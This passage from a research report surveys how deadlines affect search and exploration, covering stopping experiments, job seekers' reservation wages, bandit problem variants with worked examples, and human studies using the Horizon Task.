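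The secretary experiments show when people start accepting, but not how their standards change as options run out. *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* (Baumann, Singmann and colleagues, 2020) examined this with a task close to the house seller's. In the first experiment, 129 people each made 200 attempts to buy a plane ticket as cheaply as possible. In each attempt they saw up to ten prices, one at a time, with an average of $180 and a standard deviation of $20. They couldn't return to a price they had rejected, and had to take the tenth if they reached it. They had first practised until they knew how prices varied, and the screen always showed how many tickets were left.

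Everyone's highest acceptable price rose linearly over the sequence, which means their standards fell. A model with a starting price, a constant increase and a measure of randomness fitted the choices almost as well as one with a separate threshold for each ticket.

The optimal thresholds rise mostly in the last three steps, not in a straight line. Working backwards as for the house seller, the best buyer would accept up to about $156 for the first ticket, $164 for the sixth and $180 for the ninth. Participants were therefore too lenient at first and too strict near the end. They accepted the ninth ticket only 28% of the time, compared with 50% under the best rule. They stopped after 4.7 tickets on average, instead of 5.2, and earned about 6% less than they could have.

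A second experiment, with 272 people in three groups, varied how common cheap tickets were. People searched too long when cheap tickets were rare and stopped too early when they were common. The best straight-line rule produces the same pattern, whereas the optimal rule calls for more search when cheap tickets are common. A third experiment used the price ranges of 60 products on Amazon and gave the same results as the first.

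All these sequences had ten options, so the falling standards are only limited evidence that people respond to the horizon. Someone who got tired of looking would also become less demanding.

Christian and colleagues recruited 2,520 people to play the restaurant game once each, for 7, 14 or 28 nights. The experiment used four distributions of restaurant quality, all with an average of 50, and participants saw 84 examples before starting. Players normally find a good restaurant early and stop exploring, which leaves few late choices to study. The experimenters therefore secretly capped the quality of new restaurants for part of the game in some conditions.

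Thresholds again fell in a straight line with the proportion of nights remaining. That proportion described people's choices better than the number of nights remaining or already past. People also adjusted their thresholds to the distribution in roughly the right way, setting them higher when very good restaurants were possible. They explored more in the first few nights than the straight line predicts, but their average scores were still close to the best achievable.

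People lower their standards as a deadline approaches, though not exactly as the theory prescribes. With seven nights left, the best threshold is the same whether the whole visit is seven nights or 28. But people at the start of a seven-night visit had a higher threshold than people in the last week of a 28-night visit. They seemed to respond to how far through the visit they were, as well as to how much time they had left to enjoy a discovery.

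Participants' choices fitted falling thresholds, but they may not have known they were using them. In an earlier card game with a similar structure, participants' choices fitted a steadily falling threshold, but when asked, they described thresholds that didn't fall.

Evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. Baumann and colleagues found no improvement over 200 attempts. Christian and colleagues let each person play only once, so their study doesn't address the question. In *Learning When to Stop Searching*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues had thousands of people play a secretary game repeatedly, with values always drawn from the same distribution. Performance improved quickly, and after a few games players' estimated thresholds were close to optimal. These players started without knowing the distribution, whereas Baumann's participants had already learned it. Much of the improvement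 may therefore have come from learning about the values rather than learning when to stop.

People don't always stop too early, either. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* reports an experiment in which people had only five chances, with values drawn uniformly, and held out for more than the optimal thresholds. The study tested regret as one explanation: people refuse any option worse than one they have already passed up. They therefore raise their standards after a missed opportunity, although the lost option has no bearing on what is still to come.

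### Job seekers whose benefits run out

The closest everyday counterpart to a falling threshold is the reservation wage, the lowest wage a job seeker would accept. Unemployment benefits often end on a known date, and economists have used this to test whether reservation wages fall as the date approaches.

The end of benefits is not the end of the search, so the theory differs slightly from the house seller's. Suppose an unemployed worker gets one job offer a week, worth between 0 and 1 over the life of the job, and can't go back to a rejected one. Each week of searching costs 0.02 while benefits last and 0.08 afterwards. Once benefits have ended, every week looks the same, and the worker should accept any offer above 0.60. Working backwards from there gives these thresholds:

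| Weeks of benefits left | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.787 |
| 4 | 0.742 |
| 2 | 0.698 |
| 1 | 0.660 |
| 0 | 0.600 |

The worker's standard falls until benefits end and then stays level. In an experiment with a fixed last round, the standard would keep falling to the end.

Field studies find a small decline in the predicted direction. For *A Contribution to the Empirics of Reservation Wages*, Krueger and Mueller (2016) interviewed unemployed workers in New Jersey every week for up to 24 weeks. The lowest wage people said they would accept fell by roughly a tenth of a percent per week, or about 2% over the whole period. Because the survey followed the same people, the decline can't come from choosier workers finding jobs and leaving the sample. However, people's stated minimum can differ from what they accept when an offer arrives.

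Marinescu and Skandalis (2021), in *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search Behavior*, used records of the applications French job seekers sent through an online platform. In the year before benefits ran out, the wages of the jobs people applied for fell by about 2.4%, and the number of applications rose by at least half. The data are actual applications rather than survey answers, but the wage of a job someone applies for is only an indirect sign of the lowest wage they would take.

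Reservation wages may fall for reasons other than the approaching end of benefits. Workers may be using up their savings, or they may have learned from rejections that their prospects are worse than they thought. A survey that tracks reservation wages only by time since job loss can't separate these effects from that of the deadline. Comparing people whose benefits end on different dates gives better evidence, because they can have been unemployed for equally long but have different amounts of time left.

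## Cases where a nearer deadline does not reduce exploration

In the standard bandit problem, every round gives a reward, the chooser wants the highest expected total, the options stay the same, and only the option in use produces evidence. Jacko's survey covers only this problem. It lists as separate problems the versions where only the final period gives a reward, where options are correlated, or where options change. In some of these versions, a nearer deadline does not affect exploration until very late, and in others it increases behaviour that resembles exploration.

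Most of the cases below change one term in the approximate formula for a trial's net value, such as the trial's cost or the number of later choices. In the exception, the chooser is trying to reach a target instead of maximising the expected total.

### Only the final choice pays

A cosmetics company tests several formulas for a cream so that it can sell the best one, and the results for the test panel matter only as evidence. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts this with a trial for a severe disease, where the patients in the trial are the people who need curing. The company has some test rounds whose payoffs don't count, and then it recommends one option. Simple regret is the amount by which that option's average payoff falls short of the best one's. The regret measured so far is called cumulative regret.

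When only the final choice earns a reward, trials sacrifice nothing, so the lost-reward term in the formula is zero. In the noisy version of this report's first example, where every round counted, a first trial was worthwhile only with six or more rounds left. Here, testing is useful with just two test rounds. The untried option wins both tests with probability 0.29, and two wins raise its expected payoff to 0.68, above the familiar option's 0.6. Testing therefore raises the expected payoff of the final choice from 0.600 to 0.623. The chooser should test in every available round, whether there are two or two thousand. A nearer deadline allows fewer tests and makes the final choice less reliable, but it gives the chooser no reason to stop testing early.

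An experimenter who is judged only on the final choice should divide the trials more evenly than one whose payoffs during testing count. Suppose two options have normal payoffs with a variance of 1 and true averages 0.5 apart, and there are 100 trials. The worse option has the higher observed average only 0.6% of the time after 50 trials of each, but 5% of the time after 12 trials of one and 88 of the other. The best explore-then-commit plan produces this uneven split when payoffs during testing count.

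Bubeck and colleagues proved a general version of this conflict. With three or more yes/no options, the smaller the cumulative regret a method guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be in some cases. Someone trying to keep cumulative regret low tries an option that keeps failing only about ln(n) times in n rounds. But a good option sometimes starts badly. One with a success rate of 0.5 fails its first k tries with probability 0.5ᵏ. That probability falls exponentially with n if k is a fixed share of n, but much more slowly, as about n^(−0.69), if k is about ln(n).

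The advantage of equal testing applies to long tests. With few or moderately many rounds, Bubeck and colleagues found that some methods designed for low cumulative regret also make better final recommendations than equal testing, probably because equal testing spends many rounds on options that are already clearly bad. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, which avoids this problem by running in phases and dropping the worst-looking option after each. Its simple regret falls exponentially with n/(H × ln K), where n is the number of rounds, K is the number of options, and H adds up 1/gap² over all the options except the best. An option 0.5 behind the best adds 4 to H, and one 0.1 behind adds 100, so the options closest to the best largely determine how much a shorter test harms the final choice.

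Most real tests fall between the two extremes, because the test subjects matter somewhat and many other people will use the winning option. In the first example, if payoffs during the test count in full and the company will use the chosen option for N rounds after testing ends, a trial in the last test round gives up 0.10 and adds 0.06 × N. The trial is therefore worthwhile if N is at least 2. As in Berry's clinical trial, the horizon ends with the last use of the result rather than with the test.

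*Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) puts both extremes into one model. An experimenter treats people one at a time, can stop at any time, and then gives one treatment to everyone left in a population of n. If only the regret of the treatments matters, the best plan is the one Lai and Robbins found in 1985. If every trial incurs the same loss whichever treatment it uses, the problem becomes identifying the best treatment as quickly as possible.

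They found that, in large populations, the costs affect only how often the experimenter should use the truly best treatment. Whatever the costs, the experimenter should divide the remaining trials so that the evidence against each of the other treatments grows at an equal rate. In a simulation with six treatments and 100 million people, they used a version of Thompson sampling that gives the apparent best treatment less often than the standard method does. This made the experiment far shorter, with almost no increase in total regret.

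Qin and Russo warn that their theory doesn't suit small populations, where it may be better to adopt a possibly inferior treatment quickly than to keep testing. A nearer deadline does reduce exploration when few people are left to treat.

### Reaching a target

Someone has two rounds left and needs a total of at least 2. The safe option yields 0.9 every time. The risky option yields 1.2 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.6.

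| Plan for the last two rounds | Expected total | Chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe twice | 1.8 | 0% |
| Safe once, risky once | 1.5 | 50% |
| Risky twice | 1.2 | 25% |

If only reaching the target matters, the chooser should take the risky option exactly once, in any round. With three rounds left, playing safe throughout gives 2.7 and always reaches the target, so the chooser takes the risky option, which has the lower average, only because the horizon is shorter.

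The chooser already knows the risky option's odds and learns nothing from playing it, so this is not exploration. An observer could easily mistake it for exploration because the chooser passes over the better-looking option. After a safe first round, someone pursuing the target takes the risky option in the last round, whereas an explorer would not, because a finding would have no further use.

An experimenter can better separate the motives by adding a second risky option. It also pays 1.2 or 0, but its chance of winning is unknown, with every value equally likely. In the last round the two risky options are equally good, with or without a target. With two rounds left, no target and no safe option, the unfamiliar one is better. It pays 0.6 on average in the first round. After a win, the chooser stays with it and expects 0.8 in the second round. After a loss, the chooser switches to the familiar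 option and expects 0.6. The expected total is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for playing the familiar option twice. The extra 0.1 comes from information about the unfamiliar option, and it disappears in the last round.

Biologists study the target problem in foraging animals. Suppose a small bird in winter needs 100 units of energy at dusk to survive the night, and it can choose between two ways of feeding with the same average energy gain but different variances.

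| Average reserves at dusk | Survival with a standard deviation of 5 | Survival with a standard deviation of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 84% | 69% |
| 95 | 16% | 31% |
| 60 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Under the energy budget rule, the bird should avoid variability when it expects to reach the requirement and seek it when it expects to fall short. The rule grew out of experiments by Caraco and others with yellow-eyed juncos, which *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* summarises. Given two feeders with the same average number of seeds, one steady and one variable, the birds preferred the steady feeder when their energy budget was high and the variable one when it was low. The same article notes a later correction, that an animal almost certain to survive or to starve should be nearly indifferent, as in the table's last row.

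Evidence for the rule in other animals is mixed. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in patches with variable rewards when the next patch was close. When the next patch was far away, which made food scarcer, they spent equal time in both kinds. This shift is in the direction the rule predicts, but the rats didn't come to prefer the variable patches.

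People also respond to targets. In *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014) found that people quickly changed how they used probabilities as their resources, goals and remaining opportunities changed. In *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, participants played a foraging game in which the chance of starving depended on their reserves, the options available and the steps left. Their choices followed that chance reasonably accurately for at least three steps.

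People can also respond to a nearing deadline by working harder. *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline* defines deadline pressure as the work left divided by the number of trials left. As this pressure rose, participants more often chose the option that demanded more effort, and they completed between 62% and 70% of their goals across three studies. In the example above, the pressure is 2/2 = 1 a round, more than the safe option gives. A chooser who could produce an extra 0.1 a round through effort would not need to gamble. People may therefore behave differently near a deadline because they are gambling or working harder, and neither is evidence that they are seeking information.

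### Options that change

The standard problem assumes that a finding stays true. If the options change, the formula counts only the later choices made before the finding goes out of date, which may be far fewer than the choices left before the deadline.

Suppose the untried option in the first example gets a new payoff every ten rounds, 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 otherwise, and the chooser knows when this happens. Trying it once at the start of each block raises the block's expected total from 6.00 to 6.44. The best plan includes ten trials with 100 rounds left and five with 50 left, but the decision in each block is the same. With 100 rounds, the chooser tries the option in round 91 just as in round 1. The deadline matters only if it leaves a final block of one or two rounds, which is too short for a trial to raise the expected total.

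*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) uses the term "information durability" for how much a current observation affects beliefs about later rewards. In its main example, one coin lands heads with a known probability of 0.99 and pays $1 for heads. A second coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. After each toss, there is a 99% chance that a new coin, drawn the same way, secretly replaces the second one.

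One toss of the second coin shows which kind it is, and costs 49 cents in expected payoff. But even after heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is only 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, so the chooser would go back to the first coin. The result can't change any later choice, so exploration is worthless even if the game never ends. Thompson sampling doesn't account for this. It chooses the second coin in at least 49.5% of rounds and earns an average of at most 75 cents a round, compared with 99 cents from always choosing the first coin.

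In the same example, exploration is worthwhile in an endless game only if the second coin lasts at least about 99 rounds on average. With a lower replacement probability r, the chance of another heads after seeing one is 1 − r/2. The chooser keeps the second coin until it shows tails, gaining 0.01 − r/2 a toss over about 2/r tosses, or 0.02/r − 1 in total. The first toss shows heads only half the time, so half of this total must exceed 0.49, which requires r to be below about 1.01%. If the second coin never changed, the chooser would likewise need more than 98 later rounds to make a trial worthwhile. Findings that soon go out of date discourage exploration in much the same way as a near deadline, and having plenty of time before the deadline doesn't make up for this.

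A chooser has to keep testing options when their payoffs have a moderate chance of changing. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) studied options whose payoffs stay constant for a while and then change at unknown times. Ordinary UCB rules do badly on this problem because they test worse-looking options too rarely. A rule that tests such an option about ln(T) times in T rounds leaves average gaps of T/ln(T) rounds between tests, or about 1,100 rounds when T is 10,000, and the option can become the best and go unnoticed for that long. Garivier and Moulines proved that any rule with logarithmic regret when payoffs are fixed must sometimes have regret of at least the order of T/ln(T) when payoffs can change.

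When reward distributions change over time, discounted UCB gives recent results more weight, and sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ rounds. As old results lose weight or drop out of the window, the exploration bonus of a neglected option rises until the algorithm tries it again, so exploration continues until play ends. The drawback is that regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, whereas it can grow logarithmically when the distributions stay fixed.

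These rules set how much weight to give old results, but they don't account for whether a new result will stay useful. Predictive sampling, an alternative from Liu and colleagues, favours options whose results will remain informative, and it outperformed Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated.

### Learning without exploring

Giving up immediate payoff to explore is only worthwhile if the chooser wouldn't otherwise get the information. Suppose someone else will publish the untried option's payoff before the second round. In the first example with ten rounds, trying that option now gives an expected total of 6.44, while taking the familiar option and waiting gives 0.6 + 9 × 0.66 = 6.54. Waiting is better by 0.10, the expected first-round payoff that the trial gives up, however many rounds remain.

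If the result will arrive before the fourth round, a chooser who runs the trial now has the information for two extra rounds. Those rounds are worth 0.12, so the trial has a net gain of 0.02. The gain is the same with four rounds left or four thousand, because the chooser would have the information from the fourth round on even without the trial. A nearer deadline reduces exploration only when it reduces the number of rounds in which the finding is still true and the chooser would not otherwise have it.

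Information can also come from the familiar option itself, if the options are related. In a variant of the first example, the familiar option pays 0.6 when the other pays 0.9, and 0.7 when the other pays 0.4. The chooser still gives the 0.9 case a probability of 0.2, so the expected payoff is 0.68 for the familiar option and 0.5 for the untried one. Choosing the familiar option first also reveals the other's payoff, and the chooser switches if the familiar option pays 0.6. A separate trial of the untried option would gain nothing, so the length of the horizon does not affect the first choice.

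In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out in general when pure exploitation succeeds. Pure exploitation here means always taking the option that looks best given the results so far and the known relations between options. They call a problem self-identifiable if knowing any worse option's true average would be enough to show that it isn't the best. In such a problem, the regret from pure exploitation grows only logarithmically. For example, if two options have success rates known to add up to 1, someone who learns that one succeeds 30% of the time knows that the other succeeds 70% of the time.

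If the problem isn't self-identifiable, there is a decoy, a different set of payoffs that gives one of the worse options its true payoff but makes it the best option. In the original first example, the familiar option pays 0.6 whether the other pays 0.9 or 0.4. A chooser who believes the other pays 0.4 therefore stays with the familiar option and never sees evidence against that belief. Slivkins and colleagues proved that, after one initial trial of each option, pure exploitation has some chance of getting stuck on a decoy forever. With independent yes/no options and success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, there is a 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% chance that the better option fails its initial trial and the other succeeds, after which the chooser never tries the better option again.

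Results from Slivkins and colleagues suggest that pure exploitation rarely teaches the chooser enough when every round presents the same choice. In that setting, it fails for almost all problems in which payoffs are a linear function of an option's features. It does better when circumstances vary from round to round. A doctor who gives each patient the treatment that looks best for them may use every treatment often, because patients differ, and so learn about all of them. Slivkins and colleagues found that this can succeed if the circumstances are diverse enough and payoffs depend on them linearly. However, they define success by regret in an endless game, and the chance of getting stuck can be tiny, so a chooser with a short horizon could reasonably rely on exploitation in some problems that they class as failures.

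### Research before a single decision

A family choosing a house can visit and revisit several before buying one. Visits take effort and never show for certain how good a house is. *Optimal exploration* (Austen-Smith and Martinelli, 2018) models this kind of problem with a deadline. Each alternative is either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0. In each period, the chooser can stop and take one, or pay a cost c to research one. Research gives good or bad news that is correct with probability q. The chooser also discounts later payoffs.

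Unlike the cosmetics company, this chooser pays for every test, so a shorter horizon still reduces exploration. Austen-Smith and Martinelli proved that any beliefs that justify research with a few periods left also justify it with more periods left. One example has two alternatives with chances of 0.6 and 0.4 of being good, q = 0.7, c = 0.01 and no discounting.

- With one period for research, the best study raises the expected payoff from 0.600 to 0.604 before its cost, so it isn't worthwhile.
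- With two periods, researching the first alternative, stopping after good news and researching again after bad news gives 0.631 after costs.

A deadline also changes which alternative to research. With one period left, the chooser is indifferent between the most promising alternative and the second most promising, and should never research any other. The reason is that the result only matters if one of the two is good and the other is bad. A study of either one then points to the good one with probability q. With chances of 0.6 and 0.5 and q = 0.7, both studies give an expected payoff of

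0.6 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.65

before costs.

With two periods left, the chooser may no longer be indifferent between researching the top alternative and researching the second-best. If one study might lead to another, it is sensible either to research the top alternative and stop after good news, or to research the second-best and stop after bad news. With only two alternatives and no discounting, both plans lead to equally good choices, so the better plan is the one more likely to end after one study.

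| Chances that the two alternatives are good | Second study needed if starting with the top one | Second study needed if starting with the second one | Better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 38% | 58% | Top |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 58% | 38% | Second |

Optimistic choosers should look for good news about their favourite, while pessimistic choosers should look for bad news about the runner-up so they can settle for the favourite. Discounting favours starting with the favourite, because good news about it brings the payoff sooner.

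The chances of a third alternative can also affect which of the top two to research, because bad news about the favourite may bring the third into contention. An index that depends on one alternative alone therefore cannot give the best plan. With three periods left, there are some beliefs for which starting with the third alternative is as good as starting with either of the others. These beliefs are rare, making up about 0.1% of all possible beliefs in a computed example with three alternatives, q = 0.7, c = 0.002 and a discount factor of 0.98. For about half of all beliefs, the chooser should stop at once. The most common plan that involves research starts with the top alternative and stops as soon as there is good news about it.

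### How each assumption changes the horizon effect

| Assumption | Effect of a nearer deadline on exploration |
|---|---|
| Standard problem: every round pays, options are fixed, only the chosen one gives evidence | Lowers it, for a given belief |
| Only the final choice pays and tests are free | None on the share of rounds spent testing, which stays at 100%; fewer tests in total |
| Testing must end soon, but many people will use the result | Little, as long as the later use is large |
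| The chooser must reach a target | Can increase risk-taking, which isn't exploration |
| Options change | None until the deadline is nearer than the end of a finding's useful life |
| Results will arrive anyway | None until the deadline is nearer than their arrival |
| Using the best-looking option reveals enough about the others | None, because separate exploration isn't needed at any horizon |
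| Costly research comes before one decision | Lowers it, and can change which alternative to research |

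## Do people explore less when fewer choices remain?

In the standard bandit problem, a person with given beliefs about the options should explore less when fewer choices remain. Most people couldn't calculate the optimal index in their heads, but they might still explore less as the horizon shrinks. Testing this requires separating the effect of the horizon from the effect of learning, because in an ordinary sequence of choices people learn about the options as their remaining choices run out.

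### A decline without any exploration

Suppose a player has seen one result from slot machine A and three from slot machine B, and now has six free choices. The player never explores and always takes the machine with the higher average so far. Suppose also that new results never change which machine that is, and that machine A has the higher average in half of all games.

| Free choice | Earlier plays of A and B, if A looks better | Share of all games in which the player takes the less-known machine |
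|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | Neither is less known |
| 4 | 4 and 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 and 3 | 0% |
| 6 | 6 and 3 | 0% |

The player ignored the horizon and would start the same way with 600 choices left. They still stopped choosing the less-known machine, because playing a machine makes it better known. An observer who counted every choice of the less-known machine as exploration would therefore conclude that the player explored half the time at first and stopped towards the end.

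Psychologists distinguish two kinds of exploration, which can be hard to tell apart after the first few choices. Directed exploration is a preference for an option because less is known about it. Random exploration is added variability in choice, which sometimes leads people to the less-known or worse-looking option. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) explain in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* that people learn only about the options they choose and mostly choose the ones that pay well. After a few rounds the better-paying option is usually also the better-known one, so choosing the other could be either kind of exploration. In their experiment with 25 people, choices of the less-known slot machine and of the lower-paying one both became rarer over six free choices. They could not tell from this whether directed exploration, random exploration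 or both had declined.

### The Horizon Task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, designed an experiment that avoids this problem. In the Horizon Task, people play many short games, each with a new pair of slot machines:

- Each machine pays between 1 and 100 points. Its payoffs vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 8. One machine has a higher average, but the player doesn't know which.
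- The screen shows from the start how long the game will last.
- For the first four rounds, the experimenter tells the player which machine to choose. In "unequal" games the player tries one machine once and the other three times. In "equal" games they try each machine twice.
- The player then has either one free choice or six, and tries to earn as many points as possible.

The comparison uses only the first free choice. Players who have seen the same four results know the same things about the machines, whether they have one choice left or six. If they choose differently, it can't be because some learned more during the game.

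In unequal games, people know less about the machine they have tried only once. If they choose it more often with six free choices than with one, they are exploring in a directed way. In equal games, both machines are equally well known, so people who choose the machine with the lower average more often with six free choices than with one are choosing more randomly. Some people like or dislike uncertain options whatever the horizon, and some are careless. These tendencies should affect both game lengths, so comparing the two removes much of their influence.

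The researchers also fit a model to each person's choices. The chance of choosing the left machine is

1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A × ΔI + B) / (√2 × σ)))

where:

- ΔR is the left machine's average so far minus the right machine's
- ΔI is 1 if the left machine is the less-known one, −1 if the right one is, and 0 in equal games
- A is the information bonus, in points
- B is any habit of favouring the left side
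- σ is the amount of noise in the decision

An information bonus of 3 means the player is indifferent between a machine with an average of 50 after three tries and one with an average of 47 after a single try. More noise makes the player less likely to choose the machine that looks better. With the other terms at zero, if σ rises from 5 to 10 points, the chance of choosing a machine that looks 10 points better falls from 80% to 67%.

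*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports these measures for 46 people. The information bonus was larger with six free choices than with one, and so was the decision noise in both equal and unequal games. Each difference was at least five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. On average, people did less of both kinds of exploration when they had only one choice left.

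### How large the adjustment is

According to *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism for reduced random* (Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues, 2025), the best strategy in the Horizon Task also explores less when fewer choices remain, but only by lowering its information bonus, from 3 points with six free choices to 0 points with one. It has no decision noise at either horizon.

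The optimal strategy has no noise in an equal game because one more try of either machine would be about equally informative, so the player has nothing to gain by starting with the one that looks worse, however many choices remain. The increase in directed exploration agrees with the theory, but the increase in random exploration doesn't follow from it. Added randomness can still be a simple substitute for calculation, as in Thompson sampling.

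The directed adjustment should also have only a small effect on how often people choose the less-known machine. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026), the two machines' averages differ by 4, 8, 12 or 20 points. If these gaps are equally common, a perfect player with one free choice takes the less-known machine in 50% of unequal games, because it looks better half the time. With six free choices and a bonus of 3 points, the figure rises only to about 57%.

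Measured changes in students vary widely between studies. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, tested 82 people. Participants chose the less-known machine 51.5% of the time with one free choice and 54.9% with six, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.084). Choices of the lower-paying machine in equal games rose more clearly, from 28.8% to 35.5%. Only 47 of the 82 participants showed an increase in directed exploration, and 57 showed one in random exploration. If the horizon had no effect, about 41 would have shown each increase by chance.

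The next table shows each study's average change divided by how much that change varied from person to person. Feng and colleagues' figures come from the fitted bonus and noise, and the others come from the share of choices.

| Study | People | Directed exploration | Random exploration, equal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 46 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Sadeghiyeh and colleagues | 82 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
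| Wang and Wilson | 65 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

All six changes are in the same direction, but the largest is about five times the smallest. Wang and Wilson left out 15 of their 80 participants, who did no better than guessing at the end of the long games, while Sadeghiyeh and colleagues analysed everyone. This probably isn't the main reason the sizes differ, since Wang and Wilson's results were much the same with the 15 included.

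### Untried options and more gradual horizons

The largest test used a variant with three options. Dubois and Hauser (2022), in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, asked 580 people online to pick apples from trees, where larger apples were worth more. Before choosing, people saw a few apples from some of the trees, so one tree might be untried while another might already have produced a poor apple. They then had either one pick or six. Dubois and Hauser had registered their predictions in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss as chance.

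| First pick | One pick available | Six picks available |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking tree | 52.1% | 42.1% |
| Untried tree | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| Tree known to be poor | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Most of the people who gave up the best-looking tree moved to the untried one, about which they had the most to learn. A few more chose the poor tree. Dubois and Hauser attribute this to what they call value-free random exploration, which means picking each option with equal probability regardless of what one knows about it. In their fitted model, people did this on 9.9% of picks when they had only one, and on 13.4% of first picks when they had six.

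With six picks, the first apple was smaller on average than when people had only one pick, but the average over all six was larger. Dubois and Hauser conclude that people benefited from exploring. However, someone who always picked from the best-looking tree would also have improved over six picks, because each pick reveals something about a tree. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much people gained from exploring.

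People who scored higher on an impulsiveness questionnaire chose the poor tree somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.17). This was true at both horizons, and the horizon affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. Counting bad choices in a single condition would have mixed this general tendency with the response to the horizon.

Comparing one remaining choice with six is crude, and in real life people seldom know exactly how many choices remain. Rich and Gureckis (2018) addressed both issues in *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information*, using experiments in which people decided whether to approach or avoid an uncertain prospect. Exploration increased gradually with the number of times people expected to meet a prospect again. In other experiments, people didn't know how many encounters were to come, but they still explored a prospect more when they would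 meet it more often than other prospects.

The second result matters because people may use some options more often than others before the same deadline. Someone moving to a new city for a year has more reason to try different routes to work than to the airport.

### People who care less about the future

In the theory, a lower discount factor reduces exploration in the same way as a shorter expected horizon. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues tested whether people who discount the future heavily explore less. Their 82 participants answered 27 questions, such as whether they would prefer $11 today or $30 in a week. Each had a one-in-four chance of receiving one of their choices in real money. A person with the group's average discount rate would value $30 in a week at about $25 today.

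People who discounted more showed less directed exploration (correlation −0.30), but discounting was nearly uncorrelated with random exploration (0.04). This seems to support the theory, which predicts a link with directed but not random exploration.

The details don't fit the theory, however. Directed exploration here is the difference between the long and short games in how often people chose the less-known machine, and the whole correlation came from the short games. With one free choice, where information has no further use, heavy discounters chose the less-known machine more often than other people did (a correlation of 0.35). With six free choices, the correlation was −0.01. The theory predicts no relation in the short games and a negative one in the long games.

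Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that heavy discounters may also be more willing to take risks. The less-known machine is riskier, so this would lead them to choose it more often at both horizons. In the long games, their weaker interest in the future would cancel out the increase. The researchers didn't measure attitudes to risk, so this explanation remains a guess.

Discounting could hardly have directly affected exploration in any case, because Wang and Wilson's participants took only about nine seconds per game. At the average discount rate in the questionnaire, a nine-second delay lowers the value of a reward by about three parts in a million. If people's discount rates are really connected with their exploration in these games, it must be through some broader trait, such as how readily they think ahead.

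### Is the added randomness exploration?

People choose more randomly when more choices remain, but they may not be doing it to learn. Wang and Wilson point out that researchers call behaviour random when their model can't explain it. Some of this behaviour may be a consistent reaction to details the model leaves out, such as the order of the payoffs.

To test this, they showed each person the same game twice, several minutes apart, with the same four forced results. Someone who reacts consistently to what they see will make the same choice both times, while someone whose deviations are pure chance will often switch. If the second person chooses the worse-looking machine 30% of the time, their two choices will differ in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs. The participants' choices differed less often than pure chance would predict, but the rate was well above zero.

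From these pairs, Wang and Wilson estimated that at least 14% of the variability was a consistent reaction to the game, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 29%. The remaining 86% is an upper limit on the random part because it includes anything that differed between the two occasions, such as where a person was looking.

Both the consistent and the random noise in people's choices grew with the horizon, by about the same proportion. One explanation is that people give less weight to the observed payoffs in long games. If a person halves the weight on the difference in average payoffs and changes nothing else, every other influence on the choice, consistent or random, becomes twice as large in comparison. An observer would see the same choices if both kinds of noise had doubled.

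Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from how long people took to decide. They used the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold and then chooses. Choices become more random if the person settles for less evidence or if the evidence is weaker compared with the noise. Response times help distinguish these causes, which choices alone can't do, because a lower threshold also makes decisions quicker. Both the threshold and the strength of the evidence changed with the horizon, but the weaker evidence had by far the larger effect.

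This makes carelessness a less likely explanation. With six choices left, a player can correct a poor first choice, so they might take less care over it. People did decide somewhat faster in the long games, which fits this explanation, but if carelessness were the main cause, the threshold should have changed more. Wang and Wilson raise another explanation, which remains open. It is harder to work out the right choice with six rounds left than with one, so people may make more mistakes without intending to explore. The randomness would still sometimes reveal a better option, but only as a side effect of the harder problem.

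There is better evidence that people deliberately adjust directed exploration, and one experiment suggests that it uses a separate process in the brain. Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the right frontopolar cortex, an area behind the forehead, and compared the results with pulses to the top of the head in the same 25 people. Reducing frontopolar activity lowered the information bonus by about 5 points in the long games. It had no clear effect on the bonus in the short games and no effect on decision noise at either horizon. The key statistical test was only modestly convincing (p = 0.036), and the experiment needs repeating because the sample was small.

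### Teenagers, older adults and rats

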